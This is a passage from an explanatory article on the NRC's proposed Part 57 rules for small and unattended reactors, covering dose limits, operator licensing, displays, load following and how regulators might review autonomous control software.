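where S is the radioactivity released, χ/Q describes how much the air dilutes it, B is the breathing rate and K is the dose for each becquerel inhaled. Take iodine-131, with K = 9 × 10⁻⁹ sieverts per becquerel, a breathing rate of 0.00035 cubic metres per second, and χ/Q = 0.001 seconds per cubic metre, a plausible value about half a kilometre downwind on a calm night. Releasing 1 terabecquerel (10¹² becquerels) then gives 3.15 millisieverts, so about 3.2 terabecquerels reaches the limit.

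After a long run, a reactor producing 1 megawatt of heat contains about 900 terabecquerels of iodine-131, of which the limit allows only 0.35% to escape. For a 20-megawatt reactor, the share is 0.018%. Counting the other fission products would lower both percentages. Even a small reactor can therefore pass the test only if the fuel and the barriers around it hold almost everything in, which they do only within certain temperatures.

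### Two ways to calculate the accident

The developer may choose between two kinds of accident analysis, and the choice affects how much the controller matters. A maximum hypothetical accident analysis assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however unlikely. A maximum credible accident analysis leaves out events that the developer can show to be unrealistic. This second kind takes more work but can justify a smaller site.

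If a hypothetical accident releases 1% of the iodine from the 1-megawatt reactor, the dose at half a kilometre is 2.8 rem, so the developer must move the boundary outwards or improve the barriers. If a credible accident releases only 0.1%, the dose is 0.28 rem and the reactor passes. The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries as a result.

The controller's reliability hardly matters under the first method, because the analysis assumes the release regardless of its cause. The second method requires the developer to argue that worse accidents are not credible. If one of those accidents starts when a false temperature reading causes the software to turn the drums the wrong way, the developer needs evidence about the software or about whatever would stop it. The same controller could therefore require much more evidence in one reactor than in another.

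Part 57 also limits the reactor to 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The NRC calculated that large water-cooled reactors hold 71 to 154 tonnes at the start of a cycle, one large molten salt design holds about 43, and the other designs it examined hold no more than 9.3. The limit is an extra precaution against very unlikely events, because less fuel generally means less decay heat and less radioactive material that could be released.

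Mass is a crude measure of decay heat, though, because decay heat also depends on the power the reactor has been running at. Ten tonnes of fuel produces about 13 megawatts just after shutdown if the reactor was running at 200 megawatts, but 0.65 megawatts if it was running at 10. Some companies and other participants at the NRC's meetings in July 2025 wanted to drop the mass limit and rely on the dose alone. The NRC has asked whether a limit based on how fast the fuel would heat up with no cooling might work better. It probably would for an unattended reactor, because the heating rate is more closely related to how soon somebody has to arrive.

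### Operators at an operator-independent plant

Part 57 calls the two classes of plant operator-independent and operator-dependent facilities, depending on whether any operator action is necessary to keep the dose below 1 rem. The table compares the proposed rules for their operators.

| | Operator-independent | Operator-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A general licence covers the group | The NRC licenses each person |
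| Training | The company designs it and the NRC inspects it | The NRC must approve it |
| Examinations | The company runs a programme that the NRC has approved | The NRC approves the programme, may run the examinations itself and decides on each licence |
| Medical examination | None | A physician must certify fitness |
| Similar class in Part 53 | Self-reliant mitigation | Interaction-dependent mitigation |

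An "operator-independent" plant can still have operators. US law requires a licence for anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls, so an overseer who changes a power setpoint from a remote centre would probably need to be a generally licensed operator. The company must report the names of these operators to the NRC every year. The licence lasts as long as a person's job could require them to operate the controls, and the NRC recognises that they may go very long periods without doing so.

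Those long gaps make practice important. The company must have a programme to keep its operators proficient, but it can use a partial simulator or the reactor itself instead of a full simulator of the plant. Neither is ideal for operators who rarely see a real fault. The owner of a working reactor, for example, is unlikely to let trainees practise serious faults on it.

Existing rules require at least four licensed operators on each shift at a single large reactor. Part 57 would instead let the applicant propose the number of overseers in a staffing plan, supported by human factors analysis. Once the NRC approved the plan, it would become a condition of the licence, and any change would need an amendment. An owner who wanted to save money by giving each overseer twenty reactors instead of ten would have to return to the NRC with evidence. This is one of the few points where a regulator would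 have to consider directly how well people can supervise a fleet.

Other provisions also allow for sites with no staff. The NRC does not plan to station a full-time inspector at these plants. The owner of an unstaffed site that uses more highly enriched fuel would have to physically inventory the fuel at least every six months, which presumably means sending somebody. The proposal defines no emergency planning zone, but the owner must still make arrangements with local emergency services. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would also allow a permit that could cover many sites or a large area, including places within population centres.

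### Displays, shutdown and load following

Every Part 57 plant would need displays for its operators, even if safety did not depend on their actions. The displays would have to cover the main safety functions, the status of safety systems, possible core damage, the condition of the barriers and any radioactive leakage. The NRC adapted this requirement from rules it wrote after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators misunderstood the state of the core.

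Operators must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately by hand. At a remote centre, this depends on a communication link that will sometimes be down. The NRC's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether a remote shutdown button that relies on such a link is sufficient. Oncken and colleagues also judged that, for security reasons, remote control of the protection system is probably infeasible under current rules. A designer might get around this by letting the centre request a shutdown through the ordinary control system and fitting a separate button on site, but an unattended site would have nobody to press that button.

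Another requirement, that control rooms follow current human factors principles, would apply only where operators have a safety role or could cause a release by mistake. Designers of an operator-independent plant could therefore be required to display the right information but not to design the display as carefully. Relaxing the design requirement seems unwise if one person is watching twenty reactors.

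The proposal would give a controller more freedom most clearly in load following. Existing rules do not permit a commercial reactor to change power automatically in response to an outside signal. Proposed section 57.399(d) would allow this if the plant has measures to keep demand from threatening safe operation. These could be automated control systems, automatic protective features, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can intervene immediately.

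An unattended microreactor at a mine could follow the mine's demand without a person approving each change. The controller could count as one of the protective measures, so the evidence that NRC reviewers request for it matters a great deal. A faulty signal that swung demand between 40% and 100% every ten minutes might never bring doses near the limit, but it would wear out the control drums and pumps.

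### What the rules leave open about the software

Part 57 would require applicants to describe the features that allow remote monitoring, remote operation or autonomous operation. As the NRC explains its proposed definition, a plant operates autonomously when it performs its functions without relying on human intervention, an outside command or "active control system input". Read literally, this describes a reactor regulated by its own physics, like SLOWPOKE-2 running overnight. It would exclude a reactor that depends on a neural network to turn its control drums, although most engineers would call that reactor autonomous.

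The NRC may have meant only that safety must not depend on the controller. If so, the definition combines two separate properties, being safe without a controller and delivering the right power without one. Most designs in this field have only the first.

The quality assurance requirement applies to safety-related equipment, and applicants may redefine that term if their safety analysis supports it. Developers usually keep the control system outside this category. The NRC's explanation of the display rules does not call for an error range on the estimated fuel temperature or the actual reason for a reduction in power. A developer could meet the proposed requirements with software that gave its overseer neither, unless the human factors analysis behind the staffing plan showed that the overseer needed them.

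The proposal directs owners to an existing rule, section 50.59, to decide which changes need approval in advance. Among other criteria, a change needs approval if it would increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally. Engineers can assess a new pump by comparing failure records, but a retrained network has no record of its own. The NRC has asked whether Part 57 needs guidance on section 50.59 or a separate process, because section 50.59 uses a term that Part 57 does not.

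In some cases, one approval could also cover a whole fleet. If the NRC amended a factory's manufacturing licence, owners of reactors built under that licence could make the same change without separate amendments. That would speed up fixes for dangerous software faults, but it would spread any new fault just as quickly.

Cybersecurity requirements would depend on the possible consequences of an attack. This makes sense for public safety, but it could leave a reactor's output poorly protected, because an attack that can only stop the reactor causes no radiation dose, even if a village loses its heat.

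Much of this is unsettled. The NRC calls remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and has asked the public whether to allow it at all for plants with low accident consequences. It has also asked what extra requirements and guidance its reviewers would need. The single failure criterion traditionally requires a safety function to survive the failure of any one component. The NRC is considering whether to treat this as a desirable feature rather than a strict condition for advanced designs. Software complicates that decision because three computers running the same faulty program can fail together.

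New controllers may receive less independent review. The May proposal would have the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, examine the novel parts of each application, which could well include autonomous control. In November the NRC narrowed the committee's role, as The Vanguard USA reported.

One of the notices of 23 November offers voluntary guidance for companies whose designs the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. A company could use it to base an NRC application partly on a successful demonstration, such as Radiant's planned 150 hours at full power. Such a run would be good evidence about the core and the cooling, but it would be good evidence about the controller only if the commercial plant used the same software and sensors.

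### Guidance from outside the United States

In 2024, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It bases the care an AI system needs on the consequences if it fails and how much autonomy it has. This suits control software better than a test based on radiation dose alone. A program that sorts maintenance reports and one that turns control drums might both be unable to cause a radioactive release, but the second acts without waiting for a person and can stop or damage the plant.

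The paper recommends starting from existing nuclear engineering standards, but notes that they do not cover everything specific to AI. It also discusses human factors and the need to manage an AI system throughout its life. It sets no numerical standard for calibrated uncertainty or faithful explanation, and it is not binding, so a developer would still have to agree the details with each regulator.

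The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, last revised in 2016, fit unattended reactors poorly. They were written mainly for water-cooled power stations on land, and they call for a control room at the plant from which staff can operate it safely. The US Part 57 definition of a control room allows it to be outside the site boundary. A developer exporting an unattended reactor could therefore meet the US definition and still need an exception in a country that follows the international text closely. The agency also requires that control and protection systems not interfere with each other. This requirement is easy to apply to unattended reactors, and it matters more when the controller is software that few people can interpret.

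### Is the controller only a commercial matter?

Some participants in the NRC's meetings argued that a microreactor with a low accident dose should have rules like those for research reactors. Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's office for advanced reactors, also compares the risk to that of research and test reactors, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*. On this view, if physics keeps the dose low whatever the software does, the controller's quality is mainly for the owner and customer to settle.

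There are good reasons for this approach. A physical limit on the release protects the public from bad software, a drifting sensor and an intruder alike, and it still holds after the owner retrains a network. Engineers can test fuel in a furnace and measure how fast a vessel loses heat, but they would need years of operation to establish a low failure rate for a controller. If every developer had to prove its neural network safe, some might choose worse designs that depend on the network for safety, because they had already paid for the proof. Owners also have a reason to avoid bad controllers, because they lose income whenever a reactor stops.

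The comparison with research reactors is weaker for an unattended site because most of those reactors have had trained staff in the building. Their operating record is therefore better evidence for the reactor physics than for the safety of running a reactor without staff.

Whether physics does limit the harm also depends on how much reactivity the controller can add. Take a core that loses 0.00002 of reactivity for each degree of warming, as in the earlier example, and suppose the software turns the drums all the way out while the protection system fails. If the drums turn slowly enough for feedback to keep up, and the cooling still works, the core warms by

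$$\Delta T=\frac{\rho_{\text{added}}}{0.00002}$$

With 0.004 of spare reactivity, about what SLOWPOKE-2 had, the fuel would heat up by 200 °C, from 715 °C to 915 °C. With 0.02, which a core that must run for years might need, it would heat up by 1,000 °C, to 1,715 °C. Coated-particle fuel retains nearly all its fission products up to about 1,600 °C, so the first accident would probably release very little, while the second could exceed the dose limit. The first might still ruin the reactor, because ordinary steel loses most of its strength well below 900 °C.

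In explaining why even the smallest reactor needs a licence, the NRC notes that improper control of a chain reaction can cause large and possibly very rapid increases in radiation, temperature and pressure. Part 57 deals with this mainly by requiring negative temperature feedback, a dependable shutdown and passive cooling. The controller still matters, because those defences work better if they are seldom needed.

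The more reactors there are, the more often a protection system will fail when it is needed. The NRC's cost analysis assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, and each could apply for several reactors. Suppose 2,000 reactors are running and each controller crosses a protection limit once a year. If protection systems fail once in 1,000 demands, one will fail somewhere in the fleet about twice a year, leaving only the reactor's physics to prevent harm. If each controller crossed a limit only once in 50 years, this would happen about once in 25 years. A single owner would notice little difference, so commercial incentives alone may not lead to better controllers.

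Passive safety systems also have to stay in working order. Snow could block an air duct that removes decay heat, or a contractor could stack equipment against it, and at an empty site only sensors could detect the blockage. The dose calculation assumes that this heat path works, so a person or an automated system has to keep checking it.

Another part of the proposal contains a fair test for the software. The NRC would let a company design its own drug and alcohol programme if operators have no safety role or if a credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could not push the dose above 1 rem. It has asked the public how to identify such mistakes. Reviewers could apply the same test to the controller by assuming that it gives the worst sequence of commands the equipment can carry out and that any sensor it shares with the protection system is wrong. If the dose still stays below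 1 rem, regulators can reasonably leave the controller's tracking accuracy to the owner. Otherwise, the controller, or the device that limits it, needs the same scrutiny as other safety equipment.

Even this test covers only the accidents that someone anticipated. The NRC writes that it cannot predict every scenario, so it would let a generally licensed operator depart from the licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public. For example, an operator could order an action outside the approved limits if flooding had made the usual response dangerous. The proposal gives this authority to people, not to software. If the reactor is unattended, the operator may be hundreds of kilometres away and have only sensor data to judge the flood by, and the flood may have cut the communications link.
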